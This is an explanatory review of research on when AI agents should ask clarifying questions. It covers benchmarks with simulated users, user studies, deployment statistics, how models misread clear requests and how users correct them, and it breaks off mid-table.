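Most experiments on clarifying questions simulate the user with a program that answers the questions. A few put the questions to real people, and developers of deployed agents can count how often the agents stop to ask. These methods measure different things, and simulated users make asking look easier than it is.

### A user who can state only preferences

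Dutta and colleagues define ambiguity by the number of results a request allows. They built a test in which a model can ask a clarifying question, guess or do both. They expanded each ambiguous request into several conversations, one for each meaning a user might intend.

| Collection | Task | Requests | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA | Answering factual questions | 1,142 | 3,649 |
| Ambrosia | Turning a question into a database query | 1,141 | 2,689 |
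| nvBench 2.0 | Turning a request into a chart | 747 | 2,251 |

GPT-5 plays the simulated user and can reveal almost nothing except the preferences that identify the intended reading. If the model being tested asks about one of these preferences, the user states it. If the model asks about anything else, the user replies "Please proceed with your best judgment". If the model gives an answer that breaks a preference, the user names that preference. The conversation continues until an answer fits every preference or ten turns have passed.

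The test counts three faults. A wrong assumption is a preference that the user had to state as a correction because the model guessed instead of asking. A repeated question covers something the model has already asked or the user has already settled. An irrelevant question concerns something the user doesn't care about, and its weight grows as the conversation narrows:

weight = 1 / I^(1 − r/n),

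where I is the number of sensible readings, n the number of preferences needed to settle the request, and r the number settled so far. Take the manager's question about senior staff, with 14 readings and three preferences. An irrelevant question at the start counts as 0.07 of a fault. It counts as 0.17 once the manager has settled one preference, 0.41 after two, and 1 after all three. The idea is that a model may reasonably explore while it knows little, and has less excuse later.

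### Five ways of deciding to ask

Dutta and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 with five strategies. These included giving no guidance, telling the model that the request was ambiguous and that it should always clarify before answering, having it consider whether a follow-up question was needed, and using an entropy threshold.

The fifth was a tuned prompt. To write it, they collected 600 GPT-5.4 conversations, half with no guidance and half with the instruction to clarify, and had a coding assistant go through them looking for recurring mistakes. One such mistake was splitting a settled point into ever finer ones. After a user had explained that a "why" question was about ability and not motive, for example, the model went on asking about kinds of ability. The resulting prompt has eight rules, including to accept every answer as final, to put all questions in one message, and not to assume the most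 famous reading. These are the results on AmbigQA:

| Strategy | Final accuracy | Turns | Wrong assumptions | Repeated questions | Irrelevant questions | Conversations without a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 63.5% | 1.9 | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 31.8% |
| Considers whether to ask | 65.7% | 2.0 | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 30.3% |
| Entropy threshold | 62.0% | 1.9 | 0.86 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 29.6% |
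| Tuned prompt | 64.7% | 2.1 | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 39.5% |
| Always clarify | 59.8% | 4.2 | 0.28 | 1.83 | 0.91 | 24.6% |

The instruction to clarify removed about two thirds of the wrong assumptions but more than doubled the length of the conversation, and most of the added questions were repeated or irrelevant. The tuned prompt removed far fewer wrong assumptions but hardly lengthened the conversation. It also produced the largest share of fault-free conversations on the other two collections, with 44.8% on Ambrosia and 32.0% on nvBench 2.0, compared with 36.0% and 19.9% with no guidance. This share varied by about 3 points across five reruns of the tuned prompt, so the gains are probably real.

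Whether the extra turns are worthwhile depends on how bad a wrong assumption is. Dividing the turns each strategy added by the wrong assumptions it avoided, compared with no guidance, gives a rough price:

| Collection | Always clarify | Tuned prompt |
|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA | 4.3 extra turns per wrong assumption avoided | 1.5 |
| Ambrosia | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| nvBench 2.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

These figures already include the turns users take to make corrections. Either strategy is therefore worthwhile only if a wrong assumption does harm beyond the correction itself. On AmbigQA, instructing the model to clarify is worthwhile only if that harm is equivalent to more than four turns. A wrong film title rarely does that much harm, but an email to the wrong person could. The burden of clarifying questions also depends on the task. Chart requests leave only a few things open, such as which column goes on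 which axis, so a model is less likely to ask a pointless question about them.

Every request in the test was ambiguous, and both the tuned prompt and the instruction to clarify stated this. The comparison therefore can't measure how often either would lead the model to ask unnecessary questions about clear requests. This matters because models are poor at distinguishing ambiguous requests from clear ones, as Su and Cardie found on questions from the same collection.

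### Why the final accuracy hardly moved

GPT-5.4's accuracy on AmbigQA stayed between 59.8% and 65.7%, whatever the strategy. On the other two collections, the range was even smaller for most strategies. These results don't show that asking is useless, because the simulated user corrects every wrong guess, so the model gets the intended meaning whether it guesses or asks. Accuracy then depends on whether the model can do the task. Even after the user specifies the 1999 film of "Annie", a model that recalls the wrong cast will answer incorrectly, whether it guessed or asked first.

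In this design, a wrong guess only adds one more message to the conversation. But an agent that books, pays or deletes based on a wrong guess may do something that a correction can't undo. To measure how much harm clarifying questions prevent in such cases, an experiment would have to let wrong actions take effect and penalize the agent for their consequences. Accuracy doesn't measure this. The count of wrong assumptions comes closer, because an agent could have acted on each one.

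The simulated user also notices every broken preference. A real user who receives a plausible chart of the wrong quantity may use it without noticing the error. In that case, guessing would lower the final accuracy, while asking a question would have raised it.

### Coding agents with half the description

Coding tasks show more of the gain, because the agent has to finish the work, which is then tested. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) started from SWE-Bench Verified, a collection of 500 real software problems reported on GitHub. GPT-4o shortened each report, removing most of the technical detail. Agents then worked from the complete report, from the shortened one, or from the shortened one with a requirement to question a simulated user. GPT-4o also played the user, who had the complete report and replied that they didn't have the information when a question went beyond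 it.

Asking questions significantly improved every model's performance, by as much as 74% over working from the shortened report alone. With questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with complete reports, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 up to 80%, DeepSeek-V2 59% and Llama 3.1 70B 54%. Claude Sonnet 4 also took more steps per task when it could ask questions, about 75 compared with 65.

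When asking was optional, the models mostly failed to choose well. Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave them complete and shortened reports at random, with three prompts that encouraged questions more and more strongly. These are results for four of the six models:

| Model | Prompt | Asked about complete reports | Failed to ask about shortened reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Neutral | 8% | 44% |
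| Claude Sonnet 4 | Strong encouragement | 3% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Neutral | 0% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Strong encouragement | 36% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Neutral | 46% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Strong encouragement | 93% | 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | Any of the three | 0% | 100% |

Encouragement to ask questions made Llama ask about nearly everything and had no effect on Qwen. Only Claude Sonnet 4 improved on both counts. These figures probably overstate the models' ability, because the shortened reports differ from the originals in length and style as well as content, which made them easy to recognize. The models are from 2024 and 2025, but the difficulty of deciding when to ask persists. Coding agents left to decide for themselves often miss necessary questions, so *CONTRA* (2026) first collects many candidate questions and then filters them. Under the same conditions, it found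 more of the necessary questions than two widely used coding agents, Claude Code and OpenHands.

### Questions a user can answer

In *Ambig-SWE*, Llama asked an average of 2.6 questions per task, mostly general ones such as whether any workarounds existed, and got little information from them. Qwen asked 6.0 and got the most information. Claude Sonnet 4 got nearly as much from 4.0 questions, because it read the code first and asked only about what it couldn't find there. DeepSeek often asked about implementation details that the person reporting the problem wouldn't know.

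Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, studied which information helps an agent and which questions users can answer. On 700 reports with some kinds of information removed, an agent's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. The best predictor of success was information about the error, such as the error message, followed by hints about how to implement the fix. This order is only a trend, since the margins of error overlap. The researchers also argue that people don't usually omit the information that matters most. That claim is shaky, because their table shows error information missing from 65% of vague reports and the expected behaviour missing from 33%, but these figures are reversed in their text.

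A question counted as answerable if the complete report contained the answer. A user can look up the answer to "What URL appears in the error message?" but not to "What internal error handling logic failed?" The researchers rewarded a small model for questions that were relevant, answerable, varied and not redundant. An agent that used the small model's questions solved 36.8% of the tasks, matching one that used GPT-5's questions. The small model asked 3.0 questions per task, compared with 5.1 for GPT-5. Beyond a certain number, more questions often brought no improvement or a slight decline, because the agent also received useless answers.

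GPT-5 removed the information, simulated the user and judged which questions were answerable, so the whole experiment depends on one model's estimate of what a user knows. A real user may have closed the window that showed the error message, or may know things that were never in the report.

### When the answer arrives

A good question can still come too late. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested the timing of an answer separately from the agent's skill in asking for it. They gave agents 84 incomplete tasks and inserted the missing detail after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions the agent normally needed with a complete request. The detail came in a user message that began with something like "By the way". They scored each task by the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded.

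On a set of short tool-use tasks, the results were these:

| When the detail arrived | Missing goal | Missing input, such as which data to use |
|---|---|---|
| In the original request | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 10% | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

An agent that doesn't know the goal commits to a guess about it with almost every action, so it needs the answer right away. These tasks took 6 to 20 actions, so the 10% point came at the first or second action. By the 30% point, three quarters of the benefit was gone. An agent that lacks an input, by contrast, can do some useful work while it waits, or find the data itself. A very late answer was worse than none, perhaps because the agent had to reconcile it with finished work. Some of these averages come from as few as five combinations of task and model, so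 exactly when the benefit disappears is uncertain.

Learning a missing constraint, by contrast, helped even late in the task. On coding tasks, the success rate was 0.56 if the agent never learned the constraint, 0.81 if it learned it 10% of the way through the task, and 0.68 if it learned it 90% of the way through. A change to a program can often be adjusted afterwards to respect a constraint.

Gulati and colleagues then let three models decide whether and when to ask questions, in 100 sessions each of simulated office work. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Even 43% of the way through is far too late to ask about a missing goal. An agent would do better than any of the three if it checked what it was asked to produce before its first action and left questions about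 data until it had looked around.

### Specialists and evasive users

In *ClarifySTL* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), real people answered a system's questions about engineering requirements. The system was translating these into signal temporal logic, a formal language for how a machine's measurements may change over time. One requirement was that if a signal exceeds 0.2 at some point between 10 and 150 seconds, another signal will decrease for the next 30 seconds. The size of the decrease is missing, and "the next 30 seconds" could start at more than one moment. The system asks about the missing value first, rewrites the requirement with the answer, and then asks about the starting point.

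Ten graduate students and researchers with at least three years' experience with the language answered the questions. Three of them handled each faulty requirement, and the formulas produced from different people's answers matched 87% of the time. Fang and colleagues report that 93% to 94% of the system's questions were effective and that the process clarified 93.8% of the faulty requirements.

The comparison with ordinary models is more instructive. Fang and colleagues gave five commercial models a single prompt to find the faults, ask about them and translate. This is how closely their formulas matched the correct ones, with and without questions:

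| Model | First collection, direct | First collection, with questions | Second collection, direct | Second collection, with questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40.1% | 45.7% | 55.4% | 54.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.8% | 40.6% | 56.8% | 53.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 33.0% | 38.7% | 51.9% | 50.3% |
| GPT-4o | 30.8% | 34.9% | 55.2% | 53.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 28.7% | 32.6% | 52.8% | 49.8% |

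Asking raised every model's score on the first collection and lowered every model's score on the second, so Fang and colleagues' conclusion that interactive methods do better holds only for the first. A likely cause of the lower scores is poor detection of ambiguity. On a balanced test of ambiguity, the five models were right between 43% and 55% of the time, no better than guessing, while three computer science students with brief training were right 72% of the time. A model that sees a fault in a sound requirement will ask about it and then rewrite it, which can make it worse.

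ClarifySTL scored 67.1% and 70.7%. Its detectors, trained on thousands of labelled examples, were right more than 90% of the time. It also uses translation models trained for the purpose, so its lead over the five commercial models isn't all due to better questions. The human answers were good evidence about specialists, because they came from people who knew the formal language and could see why a starting time mattered. Few users of a general assistant have that knowledge.

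*A Tri-Agent Framework for Evaluating and Aligning Question Clarification Capabilities* (Zhao, Pandey and Misra, 2025) tests clarifying questions with a less helpful user. One program asks questions about supply-chain requests such as "What is the forecast?", another plays a user who sometimes answers vaguely or mentions things the system doesn't support, and a third grades the conversation. The questioner arrived at the intended request in 87% of 200 conversations, after 4.8 turns on average.

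When asked for a month, the user replied "the upcoming summer month", and the questioner sometimes accepted this although it could mean June, July or August. The questioner scored lowest, 3.75 out of 5, when the user named something unsupported. Claude 3.5 Sonnet played the user, the questioner and the grader, and there was no run without questions for comparison. The only check on the grader was one researcher regrading 50 conversations on a single measure. The 87% therefore shows little about how much asking questions helps, but the failures suggest that tests in which users always reply clearly miss a common difficulty.

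### After people have answered

People like being asked clarifying questions, but the questions seem to make them less careful. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people planned everyday decisions with an assistant, such as buying earbuds or arranging a group dinner. Each scenario set three firm requirements, such as having a smart lock installed within a week, and left three preferences open, such as whether to install the lock alone or pay someone to do it. Half the participants answered two multiple-choice questions about their preferences before they saw a recommendation, and the other half got a recommendation immediately.

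A program assembled the recommendations from paragraphs that language models had written in advance. Two of every three recommendations broke a firm requirement, for instance by suggesting a lock that would take two weeks to arrive. The questions were only about the preference that accompanied the requirement.

| Measure | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reading the recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
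| Accepted a correct recommendation unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a recommendation that broke a requirement | 39% | 52% |
| Named the broken requirement in a written request | 38% | 30% (could be chance) |

Those who had answered questions also felt better understood and were more satisfied, though they didn't report more trust.

Part of the difference in acceptance arose because, with no questions, the program chose between the two preferences at random, so some people will have rejected a recommendation that didn't suit them. The gap between accepting correct and incorrect recommendations was also about the same in both groups, at 22 and 24 points, so the questions made people more willing to accept both kinds without making them worse at telling them apart.

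How much this matters depends on how often the assistant is wrong. If it is wrong in 10 cases out of 100 and the rates in the table still hold, people who answered questions would accept 13 or 14 more correct recommendations and one more incorrect one. At the experiment's own error rate of two in three, they would accept five more correct recommendations and almost nine more incorrect ones.

Another result is harder to dismiss. Among participants who had answered questions, 60% accepted a recommendation when its error was next to a preference they had been asked about, and 43% did when the error was elsewhere. They named the error in 23% and 37% of cases, respectively. The unasked preference was again a random choice, which may have drawn attention to that paragraph. But people also seem to have treated an answered question as proof that the assistant had dealt with the whole subject. An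 assistant could counter this by repeating each firm requirement next to the recommendation, along with the value meant to meet it, so that a two-week delivery appears beside a one-week deadline. Zheng and colleagues didn't test this.

Participants couldn't skip the questions, so the experiment doesn't show how many ordinary users would answer them. For users who do answer, the quality of the questions matters. Zheng and colleagues cite search studies in which good questions improved people's searches and poor ones hindered them.

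### Questions from agents in use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also asked more often than people interrupted it. Cosmic, a software company, reports that on the most complex tasks Claude Code asked a question in 16.4% of turns and people interrupted it in 7.1%.

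The most common reasons for stopping had little to do with a faulty request:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

These categories overlap, because a choice between approaches may also settle something the user left out. When users interrupted Claude Code, 32% of the interruptions were to supply missing technical context or corrections. Claude Code probably should have asked about some of these.

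A language model sorted the sessions into these groups, and nobody recorded whether a question was necessary or what would have happened without it. The figures show that a deployed agent asks questions, and asks more when the work is harder, but both could be true even if the questions were badly chosen. Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

Anthropic also examined nearly a million individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models, and judged that only 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If that estimate is roughly right, wrong guesses can usually be repaired, and requiring an agent to ask before every action would mostly waste time. Questions are most useful before the rare irreversible actions, which the question-answering tests leave out.

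### How simulated users differ from people

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators as the customers in a standard customer-service test. They used 165 airline and shop tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. Its success rate was higher with most general-purpose simulators, reaching up to 77.8%.

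The transcripts suggest why. Very short messages made up 29% of people's turns but only 1% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its turns, compared with 15% for people. Simulators tended to give names, order numbers and dates all at once, while a person might only say they wanted help with a return. When something went wrong, simulators were more likely to suggest an alternative, and people were more likely to complain.

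A simulated user that volunteers details gives the agent less need to ask questions. One that answers every question fully and cheerfully makes each question look more productive than it would be with a hurried customer. Real users also give up, and simulated conversations leave out the person who would have quit after the third question. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that novices abandoned 19% of the sessions that had run into trouble, compared with 5% to 7% for more experienced users.

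When simulating users, GPT-4o expressed uncertainty in 15% of its turns, twice as often as people did, while a model built specially to imitate users hardly ever did. But this uncertainty is only in the wording, because the simulator has a written goal and any question about that goal has an answer. A real person planning a holiday may not know whether they prefer a quiet hotel until they see the prices, and may change their mind afterwards. Zhou and colleagues' participants couldn't show this either, because they were also playing a part from a written card.

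*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya et al., 2026) compared simulated users with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. An agent's success rate also changed by up to 9 points depending on which model played the user. Simulation overstated agents' success on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on the hardest, so a fixed correction wouldn't repair the scores. Simulated users matched speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English least well. Models may also handle these speakers' writing less well, so the tests are least reliable where mistakes are likely to be more common.

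Dutta and colleagues' restricted user makes experiments repeatable. With an ordinary simulator, GPT-5.4's accuracy was 63% when GPT-5 played the user and 45% when the smaller Phi-4 did. With the restricted version, it was 62% in both cases. But the restriction also makes the simulated user even more consistent than usual, and Dutta and colleagues say explicitly that they weren't trying to imitate real people.

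Telling a simulated user to act more like real people may not be enough to make it realistic. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5 mini to behave more as their participants had, some of its habits moved closer to theirs, but its overall resemblance score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. They recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and then repeating a smaller set of tasks with people. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) tests coding agents with a simulated developer that has a detailed persona and reveals a goal over a whole session, approving a plan and asking for revisions. Earlier tests mostly checked whether an agent noticed one missing detail.

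### Which errors the questions have addressed

The experiments cover the kinds of faulty request very unevenly.

| Kind of error | Evidence on asking | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Missing details | Coding, tool-use, office and supply-chain tasks | Simulated users |
| Two or more distinct readings | Factual questions, database queries, charts, engineering requirements | Simulated users, and specialists for the requirements |
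| Vague terms | Some database queries and engineering requirements | Simulated users, and specialists for the requirements |
| Wrong values, such as a mistyped account number | One part of the 200 requests used to test Ask-when-Needed | A simulated user |
| Requests beyond the tools | The same 200 requests, and unsupported replies in the supply-chain test | Simulated users |
| Names of things that don't exist, and false premises | Tests of whether the model objects, without a user who replies | Nobody |
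| Real-word errors, such as "Burton Street" for Barton Street | None in these experiments | Nobody |
| Clear requests that the model misreads | Only indirectly, in the study of everyday decisions | Real people |

Most tests of clarifying questions use missing details because researchers can create them by deleting part of a complete request. A real-word error, such as one valid name typed in place of another, would be almost as easy to plant, but the model would need a reason to doubt the name. The test would have to include a clue, such as a home address on file, and measure how often the model used it.

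Testing questions about a nonexistent name would also require human users. When an assistant asks "Did you mean Hansen?", a busy receptionist may agree without checking, a mistake that a simulated user who knows the right name will never make. Some of the suggested names would have to be wrong to test whether people notice.

In the study of everyday decisions, the assistant's recommendation broke a clear requirement to install the lock within a week. Neither of the assistant's questions was about the deadline, so the study can't show whether asking about it would have helped.

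## Clear requests that the model misreads, and corrections by the user

A model asks a clarifying question when it has some reason for doubt, such as an empty field or two stylists called Alex, but it usually has no such reason when it misreads a clear request. The wrong reading fits the form and the data as well as the right one would, and the text that could expose the mistake is the request the model has just misread. Correction then depends on the user noticing the error, or on the software showing the user the model's reading before acting on it.

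### Misreadings that pass every check

Yuan and colleagues found that some models in their route planner misread clear requests when told to reason step by step. The request "I want to go to the supermarket and the library today" doesn't say which comes first, but some models recorded a rule that the supermarket must come before the library because the sentence names it first. LLaMA-3.2-3B's score for ordering rules fell from 95.3% to 87.2% with step-by-step reasoning, although that score also counts rules the model missed.

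An invented rule can make the planner drop a stop the user asked for. Suppose it is 4 pm, the library closes at 5 and the supermarket at 10. Going to the library first works, but the invented rule allows only the other order, which reaches the library after it has closed. The planner discards that route, tries routes with fewer stops, and may return a trip to the supermarket alone.

In a similar error, a model added a lunch stop to a trip to the shopping mall. Most towns have restaurants, so the map search would succeed and the extra stop would look like part of the plan.

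Lawless, Schoeffer and colleagues (2024), in *I Want It That Way*, describe a more serious case. Their meeting scheduler, MeetMate, uses a language model to turn each preference the user types into a short program that accepts or rejects a possible meeting time. Ordinary software then scores each time slot by the preferences it meets, weighted by importance, and suggests the best. Ten people tried it with GPT-3 as the model. One of them asked for a meeting within 24 hours, and the model wrote the comparison the wrong way round, so the program tested for the opposite of what the participant wanted. The participant thought the problem was that the system wasn't counting the 24 hours from the present moment.

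A program with an inverted limit like this one runs without an error. In a separate test of GPT-3, Lawless and colleagues found that 95% of the generated programs could be loaded. Of the times the working programs accepted, 95.5% met the preference, and the programs accepted 92.6% of the times they should have. These averages are good, but they don't show the cases that matter most to a user, such as when a single inverted limit makes a program wrong about nearly every time.

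The researchers also noticed that models had trouble with long sentences in which people explained their reasons, so they added a step that rewrote each preference as a short rule. The step raised the share of suitable times that the programs accepted from 86.0% to 92.6% for GPT-3, and from 89.6% to 94.0% for GPT-4. The lunch error may have the same cause, since the model mistook a reason for an instruction.

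A model may misread some requests because it gives weight to the wrong words. In *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors*, Ning, Tian and colleagues (2023) had two experts mark the important words in 200 questions about databases, then measured which words most affected the output of SmBoP, a program that translates such questions into SQL, the language most databases use. The two sets of words overlapped significantly more when SmBoP's query was correct. This correlation fits the explanation, but a complicated question could also make it harder both to pick out the right words and to write the query.

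### How often models misread a question

The nearest thing to a count comes from Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*. They sampled about 7,000 wrong answers that 83 models had given on 35 benchmarks. A language model picked out the first major mistake in each answer and sorted the mistakes into 17 categories. One category, "specification misinterpretation", covers models that misunderstood what the task required. It accounted for 11.5% of the failures, second only to leaving out a required element, at 15.6%. (Their main list, which is supposed to run from most to least common, puts it fifth.)

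This figure is a share of failures. If a model fails 20 of 100 questions and 11.5% of those failures are misreadings, it has misread about two questions. The sample contains more answers from weaker models, because the researchers took roughly a tenth of each model's failures and weaker models fail more often.

The category fits misreadings only loosely. It includes parameters in the wrong format, which a model can produce after reading the request correctly. Some misreadings were probably counted under missing elements, since that category includes answers that ignored an instruction. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues checked the labels by showing another model each error with its assigned label and a random alternative. That model chose the assigned label 92% of the time, but a random alternative is often easy to reject.

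The share also depends heavily on the task. On three sets of difficult exam questions, misinterpretation made up 6% of failures. The MMLU-Pro paper, which introduced one of those sets, had earlier attributed 4% of GPT-4o's errors to misunderstanding the question, based on a manual analysis. Exam questions are carefully written and usually ask for one thing, so everyday requests could easily produce more misreadings.

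None of this shows how often current models misread clear requests. The researchers chart errors by models such as Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, which are well behind today's. Xu and colleagues' tool-use test is more recent, but its rate of wrong fields includes other mistakes besides misreadings. A proper measurement would need requests that several people independently read the same way, and would count how often the model reads them differently.

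### How people repair misunderstandings

Linguists call the correction of problems in conversation "repair". In *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (1977), Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks distinguished between who points out a problem and who fixes it. Speakers mostly fix their own words, often before anyone else reacts. A listener who notices a problem tends to signal it, for instance by asking "Which library?", and let the speaker fix it. A model does the same when it asks the user a clarifying question.

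If the listener hasn't noticed a misunderstanding, the speaker can learn of it only from the reply. Someone asks when the library closes, hears "The main library closes at eight", and answers "No, I meant the one on campus". Linguists call this third-position repair, because the correction comes in the third turn, after the question and the mistaken reply. *No that's not what I meant* (Balaraman, Eshghi and colleagues, 2023) presents a large collection of such exchanges about factual questions, together with rewritten questions that include the correction. GPT-3 handled the corrections poorly at first and much better after exposure to examples from the collection.

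This kind of repair depends on a reply that reveals the misreading. "The main library" does, but a planned route often doesn't. The user whose trip leaves out the library might write "You forgot the library". She can see the omission but not its cause, which is the rule that puts the supermarket first. If the model keeps that rule and runs the planner again, she gets the same route.

In *Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants*, Mahmood, Wang and Huang (2024) found that older people's attempts to correct an error often made it escalate. The attempts typically failed to address the original misunderstanding and led to further errors that also went unresolved. The researchers put Amazon Echo speakers in the homes of 15 older people for four weeks. Because Amazon's usage logs leave out much of what people say, they built a recorder that captured each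 exchange and the ten seconds after it.

The speakers ran Amazon's Alexa assistant, which was then much worse at following a conversation than a language model. In the second half of the study, participants could also put general questions to ChatGPT through the speaker, and Mahmood and colleagues report that ChatGPT handled imperfect speech better. The escalation they recorded may therefore be less common now. But even a model that understands "You forgot the library" still has to work out which of its fields caused the omission. The researchers also suggest that an assistant could treat people's immediate reactions as a sign of an error, which would help with users who sigh or grumble but never correct the assistant.

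### When the first wrong answer stays in the conversation

Even if a correction supplies the right information, the model's earlier, wrong answer is still in the conversation it reads. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of how much this matters, in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. They split complete requests from existing benchmarks into pieces. For a database query, the first piece might be only that the user wants to find large stores. Later pieces specify that size means the number of products, and that a large store has more products than average. A simulated user, played by GPT-4o mini, revealed at most one piece per message, choosing whichever best fitted the model's last reply.

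The researchers compared this with two ways of giving all the information at once: the original request, and a single message that lists all the pieces. They used 90 to 120 requests for each of six tasks, tested 15 models, and ran every combination ten times, for more than 200,000 conversations. In the gradual condition a model could answer after every message, and its best answer counted, which should have helped it. These are GPT-4.1's scores out of 100:

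| Task | Original request | All pieces in one message | One piece per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a Python function | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Writing a database query | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Writing tool calls | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| School maths problems | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Writing a caption for a table | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summarizing documents with citations | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

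Every model did worse on every task when the information arrived gradually. Laban and colleagues summarize this as a fall from 90% to 65%, but in their detailed results the average score over all 15 models and the four tasks with right or wrong answers fell further, from about 84% to 49%. Models given all the pieces as a list in one message scored 95% as well as they did with the original request, so splitting and rewording explain little of the loss.

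Most of the loss in performance came from inconsistency. The models' best runs got only about 16% worse, but the gap between good and bad runs of the same request more than doubled, to around 50 points. Two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, splitting a request into just two messages caused a large drop, though those requests were more complicated than most.

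The researchers trace the problem to models answering too early. If a model hears only that the user wants large stores, it might write a query that ranks them by floor area. When the user then explains that size means the number of products, the model tends to patch the query instead of starting again, and part of the first guess can remain. On the coding and maths tasks, conversations scored 30.9 on average when the model first attempted an answer in the opening fifth, and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. This comparison doesn't prove that answering early lowers scores, because something else may lead a model both to answer early and to fail.

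Even when a program written over several messages was correct, it was 27% longer than one written from a complete request. On five of the six tasks, the model did worse in the runs in which it wrote more, perhaps because longer replies contain more guesses.

A translation task in which each message added two more sentences showed no such loss. New sentences don't change the translation of the old ones, so the model never had to discard anything it had written, as most corrections require.

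The experiment tests corrections only indirectly, because the simulated user mostly supplied details missing from the first message and rarely contradicted the model. When a model misreads a clear request, the right information was there from the start. But in both cases, the user's new message should lead the model to undo part of an earlier answer.

The newest models in this test date from April 2025. Later experiments by Dutta and colleagues and by Gulati and colleagues suggest that newer models still tend to answer too soon and gain little from learning the goal late. Neither group repeated the comparison with a single complete message, so the size of the loss in current models could be quite different.

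### Restating, editing, correcting one step or starting afresh

A user who notices a misreading can correct it in several ways, which differ mainly in how much of the mistake remains in the model's context.

| Correction | Example | What stays in front of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Restating | "The order doesn't matter, and I need both stops" | The original request and all the wrong answers |
| Editing the original request | Changing the first message to "the supermarket and the library, in either order" | Only the new version, in programs that discard the replies after an edited message |
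| Correcting one step | Deleting the rule "supermarket first" from a list of fields | Everything else in the model's reading, right or wrong |
| Starting afresh | Writing the full request in a new conversation | Only the new request |

Laban and colleagues tested two forms of restating. In one, the user told the model at the end that its earlier answers were wrong and listed all the pieces again. In the other, every message repeated all the pieces revealed so far. These are the average scores on the four tasks with right or wrong answers:

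| What the model received | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per message, then all of them again at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| Every message repeating all earlier pieces | 61.8 | 65.3 |

Restating the list at the end fixed roughly four in ten of GPT-4o's failed conversations. But GPT-4o still scored 14 points lower than when it received the same list in a single opening message, even though the user had told it that its earlier answers were wrong. The main difference between the two conditions is the old conversation, so the wrong answers in it probably lowered the score. Repeating everything in every message recovered only 18% of GPT-4o's loss and 31% of GPT-4o mini's.

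Two remedies that require nothing of the user barely worked. Telling GPT-4o in its standing instructions that the user might not give all the information at once, and that it could ask questions, raised its score only from 59.1 to 60.2. With the randomness in the model's output reduced to a minimum, the gap between good and bad runs was about 3 points for complete requests but still about 30 points when the information came gradually.

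The researchers therefore advise users to start a new conversation with everything in one message. To save effort, the user can ask the model to collect all the requirements so far and paste the result into the new conversation. This advice is based on the scores for single messages, since nobody in the experiment abandoned a conversation and began another. It can also fail when the model has misread something. A model that invented the ordering rule may well include "supermarket first, then library" in its summary, and the new conversation would then begin with the error as a requirement, so the user has to read the summary before pasting it.

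Editing the original request should work about as well as a fresh start, and it avoids the summary. It suits a user who can see which words the model misread. Both methods discard correct work, which matters little for a database query but a lot for an agent that has spent an hour on a task.

Correcting one step keeps the rest of the work, if the user can find the faulty step. Ning and colleagues tested this with 26 people, nine of them newcomers to SQL. Each had 45 minutes to repair database queries that models had got wrong. For each query, the software offered one of four ways to do it:

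| Way of correcting the query | Repaired correctly | Average time for a correct repair |
|---|---|---|
| Editing the SQL by hand | 55% | 110 seconds |
| A step-by-step explanation in plain language, with menus for swapping terms | 56% | 111 seconds |
| A diagram of the query | 60% | 116 seconds |
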